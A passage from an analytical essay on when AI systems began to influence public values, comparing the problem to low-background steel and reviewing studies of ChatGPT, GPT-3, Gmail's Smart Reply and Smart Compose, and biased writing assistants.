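An early date doesn't guarantee clean steel. Welders have used rods containing thorium, a radioactive metal, which can contaminate otherwise low-background steel. Some steelworks put cobalt-60 in the linings of their vessels to monitor wear, so fallout was not the only source of cobalt-60 in new steel.

A physicist can use the date to decide where to look for clean steel, then test a piece with a detector to confirm that it is clean. Text is much harder to check because, as Burden and colleagues note, current methods of detecting machine writing do not work very well. No such test exists for values, so nobody can examine a single survey answer from 2018 and find out whether a feed helped to produce it. Researchers can only compare groups, such as people with more and less exposure to the same system, which gives an average effect. They therefore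 have to rely on the date more for values than for steel, although the evidence for any particular date is poorer.

Steel also remains usable for new purposes. Engineers can cut up a ship that sank in 1919 and use the metal in an instrument that nobody had imagined then. Researchers can't return to the public of 2019 in the same way. Some of those people have died, and the rest are older and have spent years with chatbots. If researchers ask them now what they used to value, they will answer with their current memories and opinions. A 2019 survey has answers only to the questions it included, so if none were about animal welfare, researchers can't add one now.

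A researcher with a copy of the web from 2019 can search it for views on animal welfare even if no survey asked about them at the time. This may be the strongest reason to include text archives as well as surveys in a snapshot of public values. However, people who write online are not a random sample of the public, and a text archive rarely contains enough information about its authors to correct for this.

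Surveys and text archives both go out of date as the public changes, whereas old steel stays as useful as it was.

### Fallout faded, while AI use has grown

The shortage of clean steel mostly ended on its own once governments stopped testing nuclear bombs in the atmosphere. The radioactive particles decayed or settled, and new steel became usable again for sensitive instruments, so someone who needed one in 1960 could have waited.

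Waiting will not work for values unless people use AI less, and since 2022 they have used it more. One participant in a forum discussion wonders whether a future ban on AI-generated content might eventually make new text safe, as the test ban did for steel. But such a ban would fix only the text. If a chatbot changed someone's values in 2024, a ban in 2030 would not change them back, and that person's children might learn the changed values.

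The history of fallout does suggest asking how much contamination a particular use can tolerate. Bridges and cars never needed low-background steel. A survey from 2024 could probably show whether most people in a country still think honesty matters, because a small AI influence would not change the answer. But detecting a shift of a few hundredths of a point requires evidence from before the influence began. Aligning a widely used AI system to a snapshot of public values is closer to the second case, because repeated use could make a small initial influence grow.

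### Ancient lead and the rule "the older the better"

Physicists also use old lead to shield their most sensitive detectors, but the radioactivity in fresh lead comes from nature, not from bombs. Radioactive materials around lead ore underground constantly add unstable atoms to it. Smelting leaves one kind, lead-210, in the metal. Lead-210 has a half-life of 22 years, meaning that half of what remains decays every 22 years. About a thousandth is left after 220 years, and effectively none is left in lead from a Roman shipwreck, after some 90 half-lives. Experiments such as CUORE, a particle detector in Italy, use Roman lead for this reason.

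To avoid fallout, steel only has to have been made before the first atomic bomb, so a plate from 1900 is no better than one from 1940. Lead, however, improves with each additional century until its lead-210 has decayed.

If everyone knew when AI influence on values began, the rule for steel would apply. Evidence from just before that date would be as free of AI influence as evidence from a century earlier, and it would describe today's public better.

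Because nobody knows when AI influence on public values began, an older snapshot is more likely to predate it, up to a point. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance the influence began with ChatGPT in 2022, a 30% chance it began with ranked feeds in 2012, and a 10% chance it began with online translation in 1997. By her estimate, a survey from 2021 has a 60% chance of predating all AI influence, one from 2011 has a 90% chance, and one from 1996 has a 100% chance. A survey from 1950 would be no safer than the one from 1996, because both predate every candidate date.

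In this example, moving from 2021 to 2011 adds 30 percentage points of safety and makes the data ten years older, while moving from 2011 to 1996 adds only ten points and makes the data another fifteen years older. Moving to 1996 also has a drawback that does not apply to lead. The youngest adults in a 1996 survey were 18, so in 2026 they are 48, and the survey represents nobody younger.

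## Language models: GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in late 2022

GPT-3 and ChatGPT both write text at length, so they count as AI even in the narrow sense, and both clearly meet condition (a). They differ in reach, because software developers had to join a waiting list to use GPT-3 for its first 17 months, while ChatGPT was free to almost anyone with a web browser from its first day. It is harder to tell whether either of them changed people's values, because the largest experiments on chatbots and attitudes date from 2025 and 2026 and used much newer models.

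### Who came across GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 and began giving people access on 11 June. Developers applied to join a private trial, and those accepted could send text to OpenAI's computers and get a continuation back, but the company did not publish the model itself. Until OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021, most people could come across GPT-3 only through something a developer had built with it or posted online.

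Some people read GPT-3's writing without knowing that a machine had produced it. In OpenAI's own tests, participants read short news articles and judged whether a person or a machine had written them. They were right about 52% of the time for GPT-3's articles, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the summer of 2020, Liam Porr, a student in California, used GPT-3 to write a self-help blog under a false name, and one post reached the top of Hacker News, a site where programmers share links. That October, an account running on GPT-3 answered questions on the discussion site Reddit for about a week before another user worked out what it was. Its reply to a question about suicidal thoughts credited supportive parents.

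GPT-3 could pass as a person, sometimes on subjects close to people's values. But the examples were one popular blog post and one week of comments, and people remember them partly because they were unusual.

OpenAI reported in March 2021 that more than 300 applications used GPT-3, that tens of thousands of developers were building on its platform, and that the model produced an average of 4.5 billion words a day. That is a little over half a word a day for each person then alive. Nobody knows how many people read those words. Readership might have ranged from one person for a developer's discarded test to thousands for a single blog post. Many of the applications did work that was unlikely to affect anyone's priorities, such as summarising customers' complaints.

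GPT-3 therefore fails condition (b) in June 2020, and probably throughout 2021. The best study of spoken language found no sign that a few writers had passed its influence on to many readers, as Nestor's users did to the grandfather. This is still possible, but a supporter of the 2020 date would need separate evidence for it.

The first version of ChatGPT ran on a close descendant of GPT-3. Its release in November 2022 mainly changed who could use the technology and how easily, so anyone who dates AI influence by reach has good reason to choose ChatGPT's release over GPT-3's.

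### From launch to a billion weekly users

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users less than a year after its launch, according to a figure from OpenAI's chief executive repeated in *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (Leppänen, Aunimo and colleagues, 2025). In spring 2026, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cited an estimate of 900 million. By September 2026 the number was about 1.2 billion. Weekly users had grown from just over 1% of the world's population to about one person in seven.

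Outsiders can't check these counts, and one person may have several accounts. Surveys provide an independent measure, at least for single countries. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. In that survey, 44% said they used ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier and more than double the share in 2023. The growth is approximate because Pew changed the wording of the question in 2026. Use was much higher among adults under 50 (57%) than among older adults (28%).

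Reach includes how often people use a system and what they use it for. About half of American adults never used chatbots, and about a quarter used one every day. Around four in ten searched for information with chatbots, and 38% of employed adults used them for work. Only 13% got news from them, and one in ten used them for emotional support. Asking a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet is unlikely to change how someone ranks security against freedom, so the reach relevant to values in early 2026 may have been closer to one American in ten than to one in two.

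People also read machine-written text that they never asked for. In the same survey, six in ten adults said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results, more than used chatbots. The marketing firm Graphite ran a detection program on 65,000 English-language web articles and estimated in 2025 that machines were writing about half of new articles by late 2024. This estimate is uncertain because detectors are unreliable. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, ran several detectors on abstracts from machine-learning conferences and found no significant difference between the years before and after ChatGPT, although simple word counts on the same abstracts showed a clear change. An estimate of the share of articles also does not measure readership, and many machine-written pages may have almost no readers.

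ChatGPT meets condition (b) by 2026, at least in the United States, but it did not when it was released on 30 November 2022.

### Marks on written language

Language models leave a trace because they prefer certain words, and researchers can date the trace far more precisely than any change in values.

Geng and Trotta (2024), in *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*, examined a million abstracts from papers posted on arXiv, a public repository, between May 2018 and January 2024. The frequency of "is" and "are" fell by more than 10% during 2023. New research topics can make a technical term more common, but they are unlikely to explain a drop in such basic verbs.

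To find out how much of the change ChatGPT could explain, Geng and Trotta had the model behind it revise 10,000 abstracts from before its release. In computer science, the revised versions used "significant" about twice as often as the originals. So if real abstracts later used the word 35% more often, revising about 35% of them would account for the increase. They applied this reasoning to many words, including some that the model rarely uses, and estimated that about 35% of computer-science abstracts had the model's style by the end of the period.

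The estimate assumes that scientists gave the chatbot a simple instruction to revise their sentences. A different instruction would produce different changes, and so a different percentage. Geng and Trotta also point out that an abstract can have the chatbot's style even if its author wrote it without one, because people may pick up the style elsewhere.

The student essays that Leppänen and colleagues studied show that traces of a chatbot can appear in writing months after its launch. The 56,878 essays came from a free online course on the ethics of AI and ran from November 2020 to October 2024. The average essay grew from about 150 words and punctuation marks before ChatGPT to 230 at least a year afterwards, and "delve" became ten times as common. The length jumped around March 2023 rather than at ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, even though students taking a course on AI had more reason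 than most people to notice a new chatbot.

### Dating a change in speech

Unscripted speech is better evidence than writing that a word has entered someone's own vocabulary, because writers can paste in a chatbot's words without absorbing them. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, therefore searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. After using software to remove scripted episodes, they had 824,634 episodes containing about 737,000 hours of conversation.

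The researchers first estimated how often people would have used each word without ChatGPT. For "delve", they looked for words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do and whose frequency had risen and fallen much like that of "delve" over the six years before the launch. They then used a weighted average of those words' frequencies to estimate how often people would have used "delve" without ChatGPT. This estimate is called a synthetic control. A counterfactual baseline for a value would similarly estimate how the value would have changed without AI influence.

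Next they measured the gap between the real word and its synthetic control each month and fitted a change-point model. This describes a series by a straight line that may bend at one moment:

gap(t) = α + β₁t + β₂(t − T)

Here t is time, T is the moment of the possible bend, and the last term counts only after T. The slope is β₁ before T and β₁ + β₂ afterwards, so β₂ measures how sharply the line bends. If a word's popularity rises at the same steady rate before and after T, β₁ captures the rise and β₂ stays near zero. Simply comparing averages before and after the launch would make that steady rise look like an effect of ChatGPT.

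For the main analysis, Yakura and colleagues set T to ChatGPT's release date and fitted the model to Science & Technology podcasts, using the 18 months after the release. They looked most closely at the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, the top 1% of about 3,500. After the release, the slope of the trend in use rose for 28 of these words and fell for eight. The change was credible for 13 of the 28 and two of the eight, meaning that the range holding 95% of the probability for β₂ excluded zero. For the other 21 words, the data could not rule out no change. On average, use of the 36 words grew about 7% a year faster after the release than before it, relative to their controls.

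A model with T fixed in advance can show that something changed after the launch, but not that the launch is the best date. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with T set to every other month. For the 28 months whose 18-month follow-up ended before ChatGPT's launch, the average bend was close to zero. The bend became clearly positive when T reached the actual launch and was largest for September 2023. The timing of the initial change is therefore consistent with ChatGPT's influence, but the sharpest acceleration came about ten months after the launch, when many more people had used it.

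Those 28 earlier months should include GPT-3's release in June 2020, so the same test gives a rough check on GPT-3. People did not start using these words more after that release. However, Yakura and colleagues chose the words because later models favour them. If GPT-3 had spread different words, they would have missed them.

Even ChatGPT left a weaker trace outside technical conversation. Between 13 and 18 months after the launch, "delve" was about 44% more common than its control predicted in Science & Technology podcasts, whose hosts are not typical of the public. It was only 9% more common in a sample drawn from all kinds of podcast, and slightly rarer in sports podcasts.

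Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, reached a similar but more cautious result with 22.1 million words of unscripted conversation from 17 podcasts. Of 34 words that earlier research had linked to AI, 20 appeared in the transcripts. Fourteen became more common after 2022, five of them significantly. The other six became less common, including "crucial", which fell by a quarter here but became more than seven times as common in the student essays. The 87 ordinary synonyms used for comparison rose and fell in about equal numbers. The study left out all of 2022, so it cannot show when during that year the change happened, and it leaves open whether AI caused it. Geng, Chen and colleagues also found a weaker trace in speech than in writing when they compared about 1,000 conference talks with abstracts from the same field.

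### Words without values

An experiment that Yakura and colleagues ran alongside the podcast study suggests that the spread of these words need not be an early sign of a change in values. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used only one of two synonyms, such as "mug" but never "cup". After a three-minute break, participants described new pictures for another person. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 of them had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. This is good evidence that people pick up words from chatbots without realising, but the choice between "mug" and "cup" has no bearing on their priorities.

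They also don't depend on "delve", "boast" or "meticulous". Some of the changes didn't last. In the most recent months of the podcast data, which run to April 2026, "delve" had fallen 35% below its expected level in the general sample. By then newspapers and social media had made it well known as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models no longer overused it. Speakers may have dropped the word to avoid sounding like a chatbot. Researchers who began in 2025 and looked only at "delve" might conclude that ChatGPT had made people use it less.

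The student essays give a slightly closer look at values, since students were writing about right and wrong. Leppänen and colleagues used a program that groups words into themes. They found that the vocabulary had changed but could not show that the general themes had. Students mentioned "deep fake" much less often and "misinformation" more often, but both terms seem to express the same worry. Even a clear change in themes would have been hard to interpret, because ChatGPT's release gave everyone new events to discuss and some of the later essays may not have been the students' own work.

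The trace studies show that within months of its release, ChatGPT began to affect how some people write and speak, but condition (c) requires evidence about attitudes.

### Can a chatbot change someone's mind?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, run between October 2025 and May 2026, that included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three studies, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI or human persuader without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

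The AI persuaders moved people's ratings about 13 points more than the unrelated chat did. Ordinary members of the public managed about 5 points, professional fundraisers 7, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition 8. The debaters had chosen the topics, had been paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000. Extra coaching that included practice against the AI did not significantly improve their results.

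The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the coached debaters because it made more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12, and its advantage disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

The experiments measured opinions about policies, and persuasion that works by supplying facts is probably better at changing people's opinions than their values. A woman who reads 37 claims about railway fares may change her mind about who should own the railways while still wanting cheap and reliable trains.

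Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three studies rated the same policies, most of them about ten months after their conversations. The effect of the AI in this group had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of human persuaders had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the fourth study, the AI had raised far more money for charity than the fundraisers had, but no effect remained when participants got another chance to donate four and a half months later. The researchers added the follow-up to their original plan, but it is unusually long for this kind of research. It shows that one conversation with a chatbot can have a small effect that lasts most of a year.

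Moral judgements are closer to values than opinions about railways are. Teng and colleagues asked 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong to rate, from 1 to 9, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral arguments. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated the act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. When it argued for leniency, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, they rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later, though only 26 people contributed to that result. Ratings of the acts discussed with the second chatbot barely changed.

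A weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway when people answer again, since some were extreme by chance. The comparison acts started near the middle, at about 5.4, so their ratings had less room to drift and can't fully show how much of the change would have happened without the chatbot. Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. The size of the effect is still uncertain because the study had so few people, all from one university.

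Their title refers to changes in "human moral values", which is more than they measured. A student may come to see one manager's favouritism as less serious and still care about fairness as much as before. If the underlying value had changed, one might also expect a change in judgements of how severely to punish the same acts, but these moved only slightly and inconsistently. A stronger test would be to ask participants months later to rank fairness, loyalty and other values, without mentioning the acts they had discussed.

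### Ordinary chatbots and the wider public

In all these experiments, researchers had told the chatbot to persuade. Most people who use ChatGPT have asked it for something else, so it matters more whether a chatbot changes views when nobody has asked it to. There is some evidence that it can. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which people read AI-written summaries of historical events. The summaries were factually accurate answers to neutral questions, yet they slightly shifted readers' social and political opinions. In another experiment, covered in PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*, a few exchanges with a deliberately biased chatbot changed Americans' political opinions, though the researchers measured them only immediately afterwards.

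A controlled experiment can establish that the chatbot caused the change, because participants are randomly assigned to talk to it. But it doesn't show how often such conversations happen outside the experiment, or what they replace. An hour with a chatbot might replace an hour of television that would have been just as persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues say they do not know this, or whether people who would never volunteer for a study respond in the same way.

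Researchers also don't know what happens when people talk to chatbots repeatedly. Small effects might add up, fade between conversations, or cancel out as different chatbots argue for different things. A person who consults a chatbot every day for three years has over a thousand conversations, far more than any experiment has tested.

A rough calculation suggests that even persuasion as strong as that in the experiments would have changed public opinion too little for typical surveys to detect. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, surveyed 2,499 adults around the British general election of July 2024, and *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that about 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look for political information in the week before the vote. Even if every one of them had a conversation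 as persuasive as those in the experiments, all the chatbots argued for the same side, and 1.9 points of the effect lasted, the national average would move by only 0.13 × 1.9, or about a quarter of a point out of 100. If people's ratings typically differ from the average by 25 points, two surveys of 1,000 people each could not reliably detect a change of less than about 2 points.

Surveys of that size would therefore miss an effect like the one in the experiments, unless repetition made it several times larger. The surveys of chatbot use record who uses chatbots and what for, but they do not track those people's values over time. Researchers would need a large panel of people who answer the same questions about their values every year and report how much they use chatbots, starting before they first use one. Even then, people who take up chatbots early may differ from others in ways that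 would change their values anyway.

The case for ChatGPT on condition (c) is therefore incomplete. Chatbots can change opinions and moral judgements, and part of the change can last for months. But no experiment described here shows a lasting change in the values people rank highest, or a change across a whole public. Results from 2026 may also overstate what the original ChatGPT could do. Hackenburg and colleagues used models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out years after ChatGPT's launch, and they cite an earlier review which found that older AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people.

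### Is late 2022 too late?

A late-2022 date is too late if any earlier system meets all the conditions. GPT-3 is the most obvious candidate because it used nearly the same technology, but too few people used it to meet them. Suggested replies, machine translation and ranked feeds are stronger candidates, since many people used them well before 2022. Some experiments have found that biased writing assistants can shift attitudes, which is a reason not to dismiss programs that suggest only a few words at a time.

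Supporters of the 2022 date can answer that these are not what people now mean by AI. When Pew asked Americans in 2026 which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, about three in ten named chatbots, the most common answer. But this argument works only if designers want the snapshot for aligning chatbots alone, and not feeds or other systems as well.

Someone worried about GPT-3 in particular could move the cutoff back to June 2020. This seems a poor tradeoff, because it would exclude 29 months of evidence about public values to guard against a system few people had encountered. The earlier cutoff makes more sense for a collection of text, where even a little machine writing may matter, than for a survey.

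### Or too early?

The opposite objection is that nobody's values changed on the day ChatGPT came out, and that large numbers of people began using it for advice and politics only later. The evidence mostly supports this. Student essays jumped in length about four months after the launch, and podcast speech changed most sharply after about ten months. Nearly a year after the launch, just over 1% of the world's people used ChatGPT in a given week. Even in the United States, fewer than a quarter of adults had used it when Pew first asked in 2023.

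Political use has grown slowly since then. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May 2026 Change Research poll that asked 1,892 registered American voters how they expected to learn about that year's candidates. Only 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot, compared with 68% for news articles and 62% for conversations with friends, family or colleagues. The British figure isn't directly comparable, because it came from people describing what they had already done, but both suggest that chatbots were still a minor source of political information well after 2022.

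November 2022 is probably too early an estimate of the onset, perhaps by a year or more, but no later date is better supported. Use grew steadily, and there was no particular month when chatbots began to influence the public. Proposing 2024 or 2025 would require choosing a threshold, such as a tenth of adults asking chatbots for advice.

The objection is weaker against a November 2022 cutoff, because a release date is the cautious choice and a later one would add only a year or two of evidence. A researcher who badly needs a survey from 2023 could still argue for using it. Even if a quarter of adults had tried ChatGPT and all of them had moved 1.9 points in the same direction, the average would have changed by less than half a point out of 100.

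## Autocomplete and suggested replies

Smart Reply and Smart Compose put machine-written words into people's emails years before ChatGPT existed. Researchers have since found that a biased writing assistant can shift its user's opinions, which makes 2018, when Smart Compose launched, a possible onset date. But the assistants in those experiments suggested arguments on subjects such as the death penalty, while Smart Compose suggested phrases like "Have a great weekend!", so the findings may not apply to it.

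### How the programs choose their words

Both features rely on a language model. Suppose someone types "I look forward to", and the model gives "seeing" a probability of 60% and then "you" a probability of 90%. The phrase "seeing you" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%.

*Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that offers three complete answers to an incoming email. One neural network first estimates whether the user is likely to reply from a phone. This stage also screens out messages that don't suit a short answer, including those on sensitive topics, and only about 11% of messages pass. A second network then scores possible replies by their probability, choosing only from a fixed list. Google built the list from sentences that many users had written, sorted the sentences by meaning, and paid people to check the sorting.

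The program then picks three replies that aren't rewordings of one another. The model strongly favoured positive answers, so Google's engineers made the program include a refusal when its best suggestions were acceptances. For the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", it offered two ways of saying yes and one apology.

Smart Compose generates suggestions one word at a time rather than choosing them from a list. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes how the system uses the subject line, the previous email, the date and the words typed so far to build several possible phrases. It then shows the best one only if its probability, adjusted for length, is high enough.

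Because of that threshold, suggestions tend to appear where the writer's next words are easy to guess. When Chen and colleagues tested their models on real emails, about two-thirds of the suggestions exactly matched what the writer had typed. Longer suggestions matched less often. A matching suggestion saves typing but doesn't change the message, so it has no influence by the counterfactual test.

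Google later brought the suggestions even closer to each user's habits by combining two models:

P(final) = α × P(personal) + (1 − α) × P(global)

The global model was trained on billions of emails, and the personal model on the user's recent sent mail. A mixture of the two predicted best when the mixing weight α was about 0.4. Phrases that users accept go into their sent mail, which then trains their personal model. This small feedback loop mostly reinforces habits they already have.

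Smart Compose can only continue a message after the user has chosen the recipient, the subject and usually the point, whereas a chatbot can write several paragraphs on a subject the user knows nothing about. Smart Reply leaves less for the user to do than Smart Compose, since a single tap can supply the whole message. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) cites a study by Fu and colleagues finding that suggestions of whole emails led people to act as editors, while sentence suggestions gave them a greater sense of control and led to more original writing.

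### Less than one character a week

Google launched Smart Reply on phones in November 2015. By March 2016, the company said that people were using it for 10% of their mobile replies (Brueck, 2016, *Gmail Wants to Speed Up Email Replies*). That figure covers only Inbox, a separate email app. Smart Reply did not reach standard Gmail until 2017.

*SUBJECT: Write emails faster with Smart Compose in Gmail* (Lambert, 2018) announced Smart Compose on 8 May 2018. At first, users had to switch on experimental features to get it. In September, Google turned it on by default for everyone using G Suite, its office software for organisations (Google, *Smart Compose in Gmail now available for G Suite*, 2018).

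By April 2019, Smart Compose was saving people from typing over a billion characters a week on the web, according to Bank, in *15 years and counting*. The number sounds large, but Tech Brew's *0 to 1.5 Billion Real Quick* put the number of Gmail users at 1.5 billion that month. Dividing one by the other gives:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,500,000,000 ≈ 0.67 characters per user per week

At that rate, the average user accepted about 35 characters a year, or six or seven words.

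Use varied between users, and the average includes many who didn't yet have the feature. If 1% of Gmail users accounted for all the accepted text, each of them accepted about 67 characters a week, roughly one sentence. That is still very little contact with AI, and the sentence would mostly have been a greeting, a closing or another common phrase.

The count also leaves out suggestions that people rejected. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment with a newer autocomplete program in which participants accepted about 12% of the suggestions. If Gmail users accepted suggestions at the same rate, the average user was shown five or six characters a week, about one word. Users may have read even less than that, because participants in the experiment typed past most of the rejected suggestions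 within half a second.

Phone keyboards that guess the next word are a bigger omission, since people may see suggestions in every message they type. But these keyboards have usually offered one to three words at a time. Agarwal and colleagues cite a finding by Arnold and colleagues that single-word suggestions helped people type efficiently but did not give them ideas the way longer phrases could.

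### Wording and tone

People's writing changes when a program suggests words. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos studied the effect of slanted suggestions in *Sentiment bias in predictive text recommendations results in biased writing* (2018). *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) summarises this line of research, in which positively slanted suggestions made people's writing more positive, and cites evidence that suggestions also make sentences shorter and language more predictable. Positive suggestions could mislead a researcher who uses restaurant reviews to study the public, because the reviews would become more positive even if diners' opinions stayed the same.

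*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein et al., 2023) studied suggested replies in conversations between two people. Using the replies sped up the conversation and made its language more positive, and the partners judged each other to be closer and more cooperative. But people thought less of a partner they suspected of using suggested replies. How people treat and see one another is closer to values than word choice is, but the study does not show that anyone came to value cooperation more.

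Suggestions can also have a cultural slant that nobody intended. Agarwal and colleagues asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers didn't tell the model to favour any culture, yet it often suggested pizza or sushi, and Christmas. Indian participants who received suggestions wrote more like Americans, and some described their own festivals as an outsider might.

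The study measured writing style, but every participant also completed a short survey of ten basic values after writing. Agarwal and colleagues used the answers to confirm that the two nationalities differed, and found differences on eight of the ten values. Researchers could use the same answers to test whether Indians who had received suggestions held different values from those who hadn't. But with 36 people in one group and 24 in the other, the test would be likely to detect only a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, which is far larger than a few suggestions would plausibly cause.

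### Assistants that take a side

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large experiment on suggestions and opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society, and divided them into three groups of about 500. One group wrote without help. The other two used a GPT-3 assistant, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Whenever writers paused, the assistant suggested a continuation of up to a couple of sentences, which they could accept word by word.

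Participants who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue for the view its suggestions favored. Some of this was convenience, since the people who wrote fastest followed the suggestions most closely. But the effect also appeared in a survey at the end of the session, where 35% of those who had written alone said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had received suggestions praising it. Each version of the assistant moved average answers by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

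Few participants noticed the bias in the assistant's suggestions. Only 10% called the suggestions unbalanced when they matched the participant's own view, and 30% did when they opposed it. Just 14% guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions, so participants were less likely to have changed their answers to please the researchers.

Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the task. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues did so in the second of two preregistered experiments, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). The two experiments had 2,582 participants in total.

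In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some received suggestions of about 24 words in favour of the tests, and another group read the same arguments as a list before writing. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than the list did. The arguments alone therefore don't explain the whole effect.

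Even the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions moved towards the assistant's position. They weren't a random group, so comparing them with people who wrote alone is risky. However, Jakesch and colleagues had found that people who disagree with an assistant accept fewer of its suggestions. If the same was true here, this group would have started further from the assistant's position, which would tend to hide a shift towards it.

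The second experiment recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who received biased suggestions shifted towards the assistant's position, while those who wrote alone did not. Most participants again failed to notice. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who used the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

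Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others about it afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. By contrast, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes experiments in which warnings made people less likely to pick up an AI system's biases, but those participants were using the system's advice to make decisions. Bias may be harder to resist when it appears in the middle of a sentence someone is writing.

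The interviews in *Reactive Writers* suggest why. Bhat and colleagues replayed writing sessions to 19 people who had just used an opinionated assistant and asked what they had been thinking. Many had started judging the assistant's ideas before they had finished working out their own. They felt in full control because they could always delete a suggestion. In records of 1,291 sessions, topics that appeared in the suggestions were more likely to appear in the essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly.

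These are good experiments, but they measured opinions rather than values, and did so shortly after people finished writing. Nobody knows whether the shifts lasted, and most of the effect of a single persuasive chatbot conversation had faded after ten months.

### Why the experiments don't support 2018

The case for a 2018 onset is tempting:

1. Suggestions from a writing assistant can change people's attitudes without their noticing.
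2. Smart Compose began giving people such suggestions in 2018.
3. Therefore, AI influence on attitudes began in 2018.

The first step is true of assistants that researchers had told to argue for one side, and the second is true only if "such suggestions" includes ordinary phrases in emails.

| System | Typical suggestion | Where people used it | Instructed to take a side? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Reply | A short reply from a fixed list | Everyday email | No |
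| Smart Compose | A few common words | Everyday email | No |
| Assistant in Jakesch and colleagues | One or two sentences of argument | A post about social media | Yes |
| Assistants in Williams-Ceci and colleagues | About 24 words of argument | Essays on public issues | Yes |

The amount of text differs too. In the 2023 experiment, participants who had an assistant took about two of their six sentences wholly or partly from it. They probably accepted more machine-written text on one public issue in about six minutes than the average Gmail user accepted from Smart Compose on all subjects in a year.

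Jakesch and colleagues also found that when they told GPT-3 which side to take only once, at the start, it began to follow the participant's view if the participant argued strongly for the other side. To keep the model on its assigned side, they had to repeat the instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Without such an instruction, a program that predicts what someone will write next tends to continue in the direction that person has already taken. An ordinary autocomplete program might therefore strengthen a view someone already holds, but it is poorly suited to moving public opinion in one direction.

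A supporter of the 2018 date can reply that a program may be biased without being instructed to be, as GPT-4o was in the study of Indian and American writers. Chen and colleagues found that Smart Compose suggested "Did you want to meet him" after a sentence about meeting an investor, but "her" after one about a nurse. That bias bears on a value, equality between men and women. In response, Google removed every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun, but its engineers may have missed less obvious biases.

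This reply shows that influence was possible, but the comparison with GPT-4o has limits. GPT-4o came out in 2024 and could complete open-ended essays about people's lives. The largest model Chen and colleagues tested had about 500 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. They also found the larger models too slow for suggestions that had to appear almost instantly.

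Smart Reply and Smart Compose therefore fail condition (c), that contact with the system changes people's values and not only their wording. They meet condition (a) in the wide sense of AI but fit the narrow sense awkwardly, because they wrote only a few words at a time. On condition (b), they reached many people but gave most of them very little text. Smart Reply does worse than Smart Compose on condition (c) because it chose replies from a checked list and avoided sensitive topics, so moving the date back from 2018 (Smart Compose) to 2015 (Smart Reply) weakens the case.

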